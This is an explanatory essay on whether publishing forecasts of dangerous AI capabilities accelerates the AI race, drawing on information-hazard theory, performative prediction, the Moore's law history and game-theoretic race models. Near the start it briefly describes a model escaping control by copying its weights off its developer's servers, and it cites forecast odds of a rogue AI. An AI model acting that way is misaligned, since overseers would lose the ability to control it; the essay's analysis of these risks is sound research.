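# Do public forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities speed up the race to build them?

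## What is forecast, who publishes it, and what it means to speed up a race

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability. Research groups, prediction websites and the AI companies themselves publish many of these estimates as dates and probabilities. On November 10, 2026, a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project moved one of its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Until then, even the author who expected it soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. They called for a pause, or at least a marked slowing, of work on the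 most advanced models, and warned that if developers trained such a system soon, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe.

The post was meant to persuade people to slow down. A reader at a competing company or in a Chinese ministry could instead conclude that the most valuable tool in the industry is perhaps a year away, and that the instructions for making it are worth stealing. So it is fair to ask whether publishing such forecasts brings dangerous capabilities sooner, or makes developers less careful while developing them.

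### What the forecasts are about

A *capability milestone* is a stated level of AI ability whose arrival someone can put a date on. Stating the level matters because people use the word "timelines" for several different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes, among others, the time until a system with certain capabilities exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Capability forecasts are most likely to interest a competitor, because a capability, unlike a point of no return, is something a competitor would set out to build.

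Three milestones cause most of the worry. One is automated AI research, which could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, where AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Another is serious help with biological or cyber attacks, enough to let attackers do what they otherwise couldn't. The third is escape from human control. For instance, a model might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) off its developer's servers and run somewhere else.

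Developers want some of these capabilities more than others. Automated research appeals to them, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents it as a way to make advanced AI cheaper and speed up safety research. A state might want AI that finds software flaws, for attack or for defence. Hardly any company wants to sell help with a pathogen, and no developer gains from a model that escapes its control. A forecast of escape therefore serves almost entirely as a warning, while a forecast of automated research also partly advertises the capability. The same general-purpose models may bring all of these abilities, so a developer pursuing automated research may get the others too.

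### Who publishes them

A *public forecast* is a published estimate of when developers will reach a milestone, or of how likely they are to reach it by a given date. Forecasting platforms publish the most. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities and the site combines them. Manifold is a *prediction market*, where users trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so prices act as probabilities. Manifold's users bet play money. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* gathers 123 forecasts from the two sites. In late June 2026 it showed a 16% chance that a frontier model would copy out its weights and run elsewhere by March 2027, a 55% chance of cyberattacks causing major disruption to society by June 2027, and a 21% chance of a rogue AI before 2031.

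Expert panels and surveys give slower and usually later answers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the survey's median a year before.

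Independent groups also publish forecasts. One of them, the AI Futures Project, became known through *AI 2027*, a story with specific dates for how superhuman AI might arrive, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They said they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending anything, and that concrete predictions would let people check years later who had been right. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Presumably many readers had taken the title for the central estimate. This matters for the race because competitors react to a forecast as they understand it.

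Evaluators mostly publish measurements of what models can do now and leave the extrapolating to others, but their measurements can also change forecasts. The AI Futures Project named a report by the evaluator METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as the biggest single reason for its November revision.

AI companies are the best informed of these publishers and the least impartial. They can see their own unreleased models, but they also have reasons to impress investors, reassure regulators and discourage rivals. A rival may well suspect that a company's warning is a tactic. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* starts from that suspicion. In it, two labs each hold private evidence of danger, and neither can be sure that the other isn't exaggerating.

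Any of these publishers could instead make a *private forecast*, the same kind of estimate shown only to a chosen group such as a regulator, a company or a closed panel.

### Forecasts, demonstrations, targets and thresholds

News coverage tends to treat any statement that includes a date as a prediction. Companies in particular publish several kinds of statement that resemble forecasts, and a competitor learns something different from each.

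A forecast is a claim about what will happen, regardless of who makes it happen. For example, Anthropic expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to state this prediction precisely enough that it could be proved wrong, and concludes that it probably won't come true. A rival learns from such a forecast that a well-placed company believes something, or wants others to think it does, but still has to guess how much of the forecast is knowledge and how much is salesmanship.

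A demonstration removes that guesswork, because the capability already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also gave some idea of the running costs. By mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. This is a strong *feasibility signal*, meaning information that a competitor could build the capability with the time and money it has. A forecast can also be a feasibility signal, but a weaker one, because forecasters are often wrong.

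A target is a company's announcement of what it intends to build. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman set the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, while allowing that the company might fail completely. Competitors learn from this where OpenAI is putting its money and people. They learn less about whether the goal is achievable, although a company does not usually spend heavily on something it thinks impossible. Forecasts can also differ from targets. The AI Futures Project now expects its superhuman researcher before OpenAI's deadline, even though it defines that system as more independent than the supervised one OpenAI describes.

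A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards, report or stop. It need not have a date. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, and on August 7, 2026 the company confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early signs that it might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities. A competitor who knows the threshold knows when OpenAI is likely to slow down, and may find that reassuring or see a chance to gain ground. In this case the chance was smaller than it looked, because although use of computing for Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, other models took up about 85% of the difference. A report that a model has crossed a threshold also works as a demonstration, even if the report is as tentative as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"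 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early warning level by July.

People can easily mistake the effects of a demonstration, such as a product launch, for the effects of a forecast. If a rival doubles its budget in the month after a forecast and a product launch, the launch is more likely to be the cause.

### What counts as speeding up

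A *race* is a contest in which each developer gains by arriving first and is tempted to trade safety for speed. Firms that compete hard but lose nothing by being careful are not racing in this sense. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, summarising their paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a technology that gives the winner a sudden economic or geopolitical advantage, so that everyone is tempted to cut corners. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, similarly defines "competitive dynamics" as rapid development for advantage that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely.

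*Acceleration* means that developers reach a dangerous capability sooner, or take less care on the way, than they would have without the forecast. A forecast moving from 2029 to 2027 is not itself acceleration, because the forecasters may have been too slow to notice progress that was already happening.

The most obvious way a forecast could speed up the race is by making a milestone arrive earlier. For example, the leading company might read that a milestone is near, buy more chips, drop its side projects, and reach it in June instead of December.

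A forecast can also bring in companies or governments that would otherwise have stayed out of the race. A newcomer that starts two years behind may not change when the first developer reaches the milestone. It still matters, because a leader with one distant rival can spend six months on testing that a leader with four close rivals probably cannot, and because ten developers will find it harder than three to agree on limits. Extra competitors do harm mainly by making developers move faster and take less care, but they can appear well before either change, so there is reason to look for them separately.

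Finally, developers may take less care while keeping the same schedule. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that respond to a competitor's announced breakthrough by rushing out their own release and cutting planned safety evaluations short. Those companies are reacting to a demonstration, and it is much less clear whether a forecast alone has the same effect.

The same forecast can have opposing effects on the race. A frightening one might persuade a government to fund a national AI project, which would add a competitor, and to require safety tests for every developer, which would make development more careful.

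### The world in which nobody published

If T₁ is the date a milestone arrives after a forecast is published, and T₀ is the date it would have arrived had the forecast stayed unpublished, then the acceleration is T₀ − T₁. If the superhuman researcher arrives in October 2027, that date is T₁, but nobody will ever observe T₀. Effects on care are hard to measure for the same reason, because one can count the weeks a company spent on testing but not the weeks it would have spent without the forecast.

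Before-and-after comparisons are a poor substitute, because the same news affects both forecasts and races. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found little reason to change their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They and their colleagues changed them in November because they had learned that progress at Anthropic was already much faster than they had thought. If AI research now speeds up further, the November forecast may have caused none of the increase, even though it came first.

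Competitors were also hearing about advanced AI from company leaders and the US government. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives several examples: Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could come as early as 2026, a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and a White House plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. Given these statements, one more forecast from a small nonprofit may add very little, even if all forecasts together, official and otherwise, add a great deal. Anyone asking what would have happened without publication should say whether they mean without this forecast or without any.

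The response may also be hidden. Companies use new models internally before they release them. For this reason, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of firms trying to pace themselves, assumes that rivals see each other's capabilities only after a delay. A company that sped up because of a forecast might show no sign of it for months. Government responses are only a little easier to observe. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that the forecast changed policy.

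A successful warning can look like a mistake. The November forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. If it alarmed governments into imposing a pause, and 2027 passed without a superhuman researcher, many people would call the forecast wrong. It would have been a *self-defeating forecast*, one whose publication makes the predicted outcome less likely. A *self-fulfilling forecast* makes the outcome more likely, so the forecaster appears to have foreseen something they helped bring about.

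The remaining evidence is indirect. Formal models can show when rivals would have reason to react, and archives from older arms races sometimes record who read which estimate and what they did next. For AI, the most useful evidence would be a document that gives a forecast as the reason for changing a budget or testing schedule.

### Two opposed claims

The first claim is that publishing these forecasts speeds up the race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a risk that arises from spreading true information an *information hazard*. One kind is an *attention hazard*, in which known facts become dangerous because someone points to them as important, as a respected forecaster does by saying that automated research is a year away. Investors who believe the date but not the danger will put more money in. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts draw funding and talent, and they cite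 Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chip companies came to treat it as a schedule they had to keep up with, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. AI companies also behave as if information about progress helps their rivals. Anthropic, for example, removed material from METR's published assessment on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

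The opposing claim is that publication adds little speed and may well reduce it. The leading developers are already going about as fast as they can, and they have their own data, so they learn little from a public forecast. Secrecy would mainly keep the information from legislators, voters and safety researchers, who have the most reason to ask for restraint. OpenAI similarly argues that the public needs to know how quickly AI is taking over AI research in order to have a say in the matter. Publication can also produce *common knowledge*, where everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Rivals who privately fear the same milestone may each keep going because they doubt that the others are worried, and a forecast they have all read gives them a starting point for discussing limits. Sarma and colleagues make a milder version of this point, that shared timelines can help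 people coordinate safety research and regulation.

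## How a forecast can raise competitors' effort

A competitor might learn four things from a forecast: that a capability is possible, when somebody will have it, how it will be achieved, and who is close. Some of these are much more useful to a competitor than others, and a forecast that gives only a date reveals only some of them.

The forecast "automated AI research will probably arrive in 2027" tells readers when the forecaster expects the capability. It also tells them that the forecaster thinks the capability is possible, but this is only an opinion, and presumably anybody with a large AI budget already holds it. The forecast names no company, and it reveals almost nothing about how the capability might be achieved unless the date is very near. A one-year forecast implies that the forecaster expects current methods to be enough, because nobody has time to invent a wholly new kind of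 system in a year. A twenty-year forecast is compatible with almost any method.

A rival that wants to learn more about how to build a dangerous capability, or about who is close to building it, needs the evidence that forecasters publish to support their dates. Rivals could learn from METR's assessment, for example, how fast Anthropic was moving, which may affect how much risk they take. OpenAI's figures on its researchers' daily computing use are even more practical, because an engineer elsewhere could use them to draw up a budget.

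The evidence that makes a forecast believable to a government minister is also the part most useful to a rival. Forecasters could publish only the date, but few have the track record to be trusted without evidence. Anthropic seems to make roughly the same distinction between a forecast and its supporting evidence, judging by what it removed from METR's assessment.

### Pointing at a danger

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies dangerous information partly by the form in which it spreads. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The AI equivalent would be a model's weights or a full training recipe, which forecasters don't publish. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all a capable developer needs to work out the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission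 to make a bomb, and he adds that merely demonstrating that such a bomb is possible can make imitation more likely.

A warning can create an attention hazard without revealing any new facts. An adversary has to search countless ways to do harm for effective ones, and singling out a few shortens that search. Bostrom warns that if defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a promising place to look.

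A forecast that gives only a date is mostly an attention hazard, but one that also details how AI systems would take over research is partly an idea hazard. Bostrom's definitions fit forecasts imperfectly, because he limits them to true information and nobody knows whether a forecast is true when it appears. A mistaken forecast could attract just as much money as a correct one. Bostrom also does not say how common these harms are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. He adds that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. A forecasting group would run that risk if it conspicuously took down its dates.

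Ayman al-Zawahiri, a senior figure in al-Qaeda, described an attention hazard from the adversary's side. On April 15, 1999, he sent a message about biological and chemical weapons to Muhammad Atif, who ran the group's military committee. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials. The best account is the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna. It takes the text from Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter who bought two computers in Kabul after the American-led invasion. The seller claimed they came from Atif's office. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* relayed the Journal's report that US officials had confirmed the files as authentic.

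There is good evidence that a leader of the group believed its enemies' warnings had drawn its attention to these weapons. The timing also fits, because he and Atif started their programme the following month.

It is much less clear that the warnings caused the programme. According to Pita and Gunaratna, al-Qaeda already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the structure it adopted in the early 1990s. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway. On that account, al-Qaeda was reacting to a demonstration of such a weapon. According to a manuscript by a purported member of al-Qaeda's ruling council, described in the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, the group wanted such weapons to deter the United States and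 tried to get nuclear ones. If all this is right, al-Qaeda was already seeking weapons of mass destruction, and the warnings at most made biological weapons a higher priority. That would still be an attention hazard, but a smaller one than the message suggests when read alone.

The warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons but didn't give it the skill to make them, and its programme didn't succeed. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist whom al-Qaeda recruited never obtained a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when the invasion began.

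The case carries over to AI only in part. Al-Zawahiri was struck by how easy the weapons were supposed to be, and his message doesn't mention a date. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. This suggested that such an attack was feasible, and it was alarming because the bag was so small. Far fewer imitators would respond to a forecast that a dangerous AI system will arrive in two years, at a cost of many billions. AI companies also don't have al-Qaeda's problem of finding out what to pursue, since they all already know that automated research would be valuable. The parallel is closer for a government that has never thought of AI as a strategic technology, or for capabilities that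 few people are yet pursuing.

### Who changes course

After a forecast catches someone's attention, they still have to decide whether to spend money. Whether the forecast leads them to spend depends on how close they already were to doing so.

Suppose a firm that cares only about its average return is considering a project to build some capability. The project would cost $50 billion, and success would be worth $400 billion (both figures are invented). If the firm gives itself a 10% chance of success, its expected gain is $40 billion, which is less than the cost, so it stays out. At 15%, the expected gain is $60 billion, so it enters. The threshold is 50/400, or 12.5%. If a firm instead raises its estimate from 60% to 65%, its expected gain rises from $240 billion to $260 billion, but it would have gone ahead anyway.

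A forecast therefore matters most to those who are undecided, and it can change their decision even if they give it little weight. Suppose the firm at 10% reads a forecast that, if right, would imply a 40% chance. If the firm gives the forecast one-sixth of the weight and its own view the rest, its estimate rises to 15% and it enters.

The date can matter even if the firm learns nothing about how to build the system and its chance of success stays the same, because firms value money less the later it arrives. Suppose the firm discounts future income by 10% a year and puts its chance of success at 20%. If success is ten years away, the $400 billion is worth about $154 billion today, so the expected gain is about $31 billion and the firm stays out. If success is three years away, the expected gain is about $60 billion and the firm enters.

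A forecast that the milestone is near can also discourage newcomers. If the leader is a year away and a newcomer would need three, the newcomer's chance of finishing first may be 5% or less, and an expected gain of $20 billion doesn't justify a $50 billion project. This reasoning holds only if nearly all of the prize goes to the winner. Several AI companies have been selling similar models at the same time, so second place has evidently been worth something.

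For the most part, the leading laboratories, which are the most likely to reach the milestone, are already convinced, like the firm at 60%. This limits how much a public forecast could speed them up directly.

But the laboratories aren't the only ones who decide how fast they go. They rely on investors and lenders for money and on suppliers for chips, and all of these may be much less certain than the laboratories are. A forecast could speed up a laboratory that learned nothing from it, by persuading its funders to pay for the next data centre. The objection also doesn't apply to companies that have plenty of computing power but no serious frontier programme, or to governments still deciding whether to have a national project.

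Nobody seems to have counted how many of them are close to the threshold. A firm that moves from 1% to 3% still stays out of the race. But a single large government that crosses the threshold could matter more than a hundred start-ups.

### Forecasts that change their own accuracy

If a forecast draws in new competitors and they bring the milestone forward, the forecast has changed the outcome it predicted. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928, arguing that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any forecast with enough authority, and their reactions would make it wrong.

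*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon, who was writing about election forecasts at the same time, argued that people's reactions to a public forecast need not make it wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the simplest version of the argument. If F is the published forecast and R(F) is the outcome once everyone has responded to it, the forecast comes true when F = R(F). On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal. If the response R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, its graph is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere. At least one forecast will therefore come true even though everyone has read it and reacted to it.

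Grunberg and Modigliani contrasted public predictions with private ones, which have no effect on events. A forecast shared only with a regulator or a company is not private in their sense, because the recipient can act on it.

Suppose an AI milestone would arrive in 12 years if everyone ignored forecasts. If people do pay attention, a nearer forecast attracts more money and competitors, and the milestone arrives 4 + 0.5F years after someone publishes a forecast of F years. A forecaster who correctly works out that the milestone would arrive in 12 years without a forecast, and publishes that number, will see it arrive in 10. A forecast of 10 years would have brought it in 9. Only a forecast of 8 years comes true, because 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.

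Suppose instead that forecasts cause alarm, and that alarm leads to restraint. If the forecast is F years, up to 12, the milestone then arrives 18 − 0.5F years after publication. A forecast of 4 years delays the milestone to 16 years after publication.

| Forecast published (years) | Arrival if it attracts competitors | Arrival if it brings restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 |
| 12 | 10 | 12 |

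The two cases differ in the sign of the slope. With a slope of +0.5, a forecast that is one year shorter brings the milestone half a year closer, and with −0.5 it delays the milestone by half a year. Most of the dispute about publishing AI forecasts is implicitly about this sign. The slope can also vary with how soon the forecast places the milestone. A forecast of ten years might interest investors but not governments, while a forecast of one year might frighten a government into intervening.

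A forecast's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it did harm. In the first case, the forecast of 8 years is exactly right, but it makes the capability arrive four years sooner than silence would have. A forecast of 16 years would have been wrong by four years and changed nothing, since 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12. In the second case, the only accurate forecast is 12, which changes nothing, while a forecaster who says 4 delays the capability by four years but looks badly wrong. Scoring forecasters on accuracy alone would therefore reward the harmful forecast and penalize the useful one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a related conclusion about forecasting in general, that people can always find accurate forecasts of this kind but often shouldn't want them.

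*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies repeated revision of machine-learning models whose predictions change what they predict. For example, a bank that judges an applicant likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model *performatively stable* if it is still the best available model for the data that its own use produces. In the milestone example, the stable forecast is 8 years. The paper proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to the predictions. A slope of 0.5 is mild enough, so a forecaster who starts at 12 years and revises to 10, 9 and then 8.5 halves the remaining gap each time. With a slope above 1, the gap would grow.

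The older theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, so someone who knew the response to it could announce 8 years at the outset. It doesn't describe this kind of catching up, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, corrected a philosopher who had read it that way. AI forecasters couldn't rely on catching up in any case. A bank can retrain its model on thousands of new loans, but a competitor that entered the race because of the first forecast may not leave when the second one comes out.

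Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know exactly how people will respond to the forecast, including how far they will believe it, and so may never find the correct forecast even though one exists. His own model separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be full. If nearly everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, it can come true even if a correct private prediction was impossible. Companies that race because they expect their rivals to race are trackers, while those that avoid a crowded field are hermits. Enough hermits would partly counteract the race by staying out of it.

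The theorem also requires a response without jumps, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think this rules out nearly every real case. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct public prediction exists in most cases where forecasts defeat themselves.

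Jumps matter here because entering a race is often all or nothing. Suppose the milestone is 12 years away, but any forecast under 10 years would make a government launch a national project that cuts the wait to 7. Forecasts of 12 and 7 years would then both come true, but the milestone would arrive five years earlier with the second. A prediction market wouldn't necessarily settle on the better one. According to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), a market of many small traders settles close to some forecast that comes true, but which one depends on arbitrary factors such as the market's starting point.

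If the jump goes the other way, so that a shorter forecast delays the milestone, there may be no correct date to announce. Suppose a forecast under 10 years brings a moratorium that delays the milestone to 14 years, while a forecast of 10 years or more leaves it at 9. A forecast of 9 years would then push the milestone to 14, and a forecast of 14 would leave it at 9. Perdomo's 2025 result handles jumps by letting the forecaster randomise and learn from many observed outcomes, but an AI milestone is reached only once.

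Companies can also help make their own forecasts come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, where the forecaster gets better at predicting the world as it is, from steering, where the forecaster moves the world towards the prediction. An independent group can do little deliberate steering, but OpenAI can do a great deal because it decides how much to spend on the automated researcher it says it will have by March 2028.

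### The forecast that the chip industry adopted

The best-known forecast that organised investment comes from the semiconductor industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that manufacturers might be putting 65,000 components on a single chip by 1975, which required the number to double every year. The forecast was partly marketing, since, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, Moore originally wanted to encourage customers to design their computers around the most advanced chips.

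Schaller's accounts from the 1990s show how far chip companies came to rely on the forecast. Schaller (1996) observed in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of Moore's Law* that people increasingly treated the law as a "controlling variable". A year later Schaller wrote that it set the pace of innovation and defined the rules of competition, and that the industry used it as the baseline assumption in its strategic road map for the next decade and a half. A shared schedule is useful because a chip maker can't move to a finer process until its suppliers have built the machines for it. It also frightens companies, because any company that planned for slower progress had to assume that its rivals were planning for the usual rate. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* describes engineers and companies who, much like Palacio-Vera's trackers, worked to keep the law going "or else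 risk falling behind the competition".

Moore came to think that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. His "almost" allows for the possibility that chips would have improved at about the same rate without his prediction.

Mollick (2006) describes Moore's law as the premier example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies turn its predictions into production goals, and meeting those goals makes the law look even more reliable. He then notes that the law's actual performance doesn't fit this description well. In 1975, for instance, Moore slowed the predicted rate to a doubling every two years. In that instance, the forecast was changed to fit the industry rather than the other way round. IEEE Spectrum adds that the law's meaning has changed repeatedly, which would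 tend to make it look accurate whatever happened.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's grades of influence: people may merely use a model, change their behaviour because of it, or make the world more like it. Chip companies certainly used Moore's law. The road map is good evidence that it changed their behaviour, at least by fixing what they planned for. The historians' evidence doesn't settle whether the law made chips improve faster than they otherwise would have, which is what matters for a race.

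AI forecasts should influence competitors less than Moore's law did. Nearly everyone in the chip industry accepted one schedule, but AI forecasters disagree by decades, and a company can't plan its purchases around both 2027 and 2047. A steady published trend that AI developers and their chip suppliers all used for planning would be closer to Moore's law. Company targets could also have a similar effect if rivals started treating OpenAI's deadline as their own.

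### Investors who believe the date but not the danger

People who worry about publishing short timelines are often thinking of investors. If a forecaster persuades an investor that automated research is a year away, but not that it is dangerous, the natural response is to put money into the race. In deciding whether to enter, the investor weighs the chance of success, the prize and the cost. Most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, so it doesn't affect the decision unless the investor chooses to count it. In terms of the milestone model, these critics expect a positive slope.

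Some forecasters reply that hardly anyone believes the forecast date without also becoming worried. They say that people who accept that machines may soon outdo the best human researchers tend to find it frightening, while those who are only excited usually believe something milder, such as that AI companies will have much larger revenues in five years. The forecasters are probably largely right, but they mostly hear from people who took the warning seriously enough to get in touch, so their impressions come from a biased sample. The milder belief can also speed up the race, because money invested on the basis of it buys the same chips.

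Another reply is that few venture capital funds are big enough to matter to a leading developer, so funds excited by a forecast invest in start-ups that build products on other companies' models. That speeds up the milestone much less than investing directly in a developer would, although the start-ups pay developers to use their models. The largest investors can make a difference, but they can also ask developers for private figures, so they have less reason to rely on a public forecast.

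This reply works less well for the stock market, where anyone can buy shares in a chip maker. One test is whether chip makers' share prices jump when a prominent forecast comes out, as they should if the forecast moves much money. A large effect would probably be visible, but a small one would be lost among daily price changes that have other causes.

Someone can accept a forecast's date and the danger it describes and still join the race, because they think a careful company should get there first. People with roughly that view founded OpenAI and later Anthropic, and each company added a competitor. So it isn't safe to assume, as both sides of the debate tend to, that an investor who understood the danger would stay away.

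## How knowing who is ahead changes risk-taking

A forecast can't draw a company into a race it has already joined, but news about its rivals may change how much care it takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much of the later work builds on. Its main result is awkward for anyone who favours openness, because disaster in the model is least likely when the competing teams know nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own.

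### Two teams and the gap between them

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's *enmity* toward its rivals. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions, because dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

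Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability exceeds the other's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the safest level that gives the other team no reason to overtake, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. At e = 1, the risk of disaster is 70% with a gap of 0.3 and 95% with a gap of 0.05.

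Now suppose that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. They are in identical positions, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, the chance that the two capabilities were close enough for ε to matter. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is esε/μ. The team also takes an extra risk of ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2e), and if that exceeds 1, both teams choose complete safety.

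With μ = 1 and e = 1, teams that know nothing choose s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. When capabilities are public, the risk is 1 minus the gap between the two teams' capabilities. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the average risk is about 67%. Both figures match the paper's general formulas for n teams, which at these values reduce to 1 − 1/n and 1 − 1/(n + 1).

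Close races cause the difference. At e = 1 the leader's safety level equals the gap, so public knowledge makes the race safer than ignorance only if the gap is more than one half, which happens a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the leader knows that a rival is close enough to overtake it, and takes fewer precautions than an uninformed team would. Uninformed teams can't tell whether a shortcut would decide the race or only add risk to a race they would have won anyway, so they take shortcuts only in moderation.

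In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each team's safety level is then s = c/(1 + e), capped at complete safety, so weaker teams take more risks. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, from the paper's formulas.

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
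| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, only a weak team takes large risks, so a reckless team wins only when both teams are weak. If capabilities are public, a reckless team can win whenever the two are close, even if both are strong. As μ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, which favours private knowledge. Public knowledge can be safer when μ is low and enmity (how much each team minds the other winning) is also low.

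### When luck can decide the race

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Real research is less predictable, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a similar race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. A state with a lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 2 and 88% of the time if m is 20. As m increases without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

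Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, whatever m is. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in less decisive races but can be more dangerous in very decisive ones. In the case the paper plots (μ = 1.44, enmity of 0.9), the switch between the two comes at m = 6. When luck matters more, two close rivals gain less from cutting corners and quickly become more careful, while weak states that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

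Openness doesn't necessarily add much risk, even in a decisive race. For the same μ and enmity, Armstrong's formulas, which exclude luck, give a risk of about 49% with either private or public knowledge.

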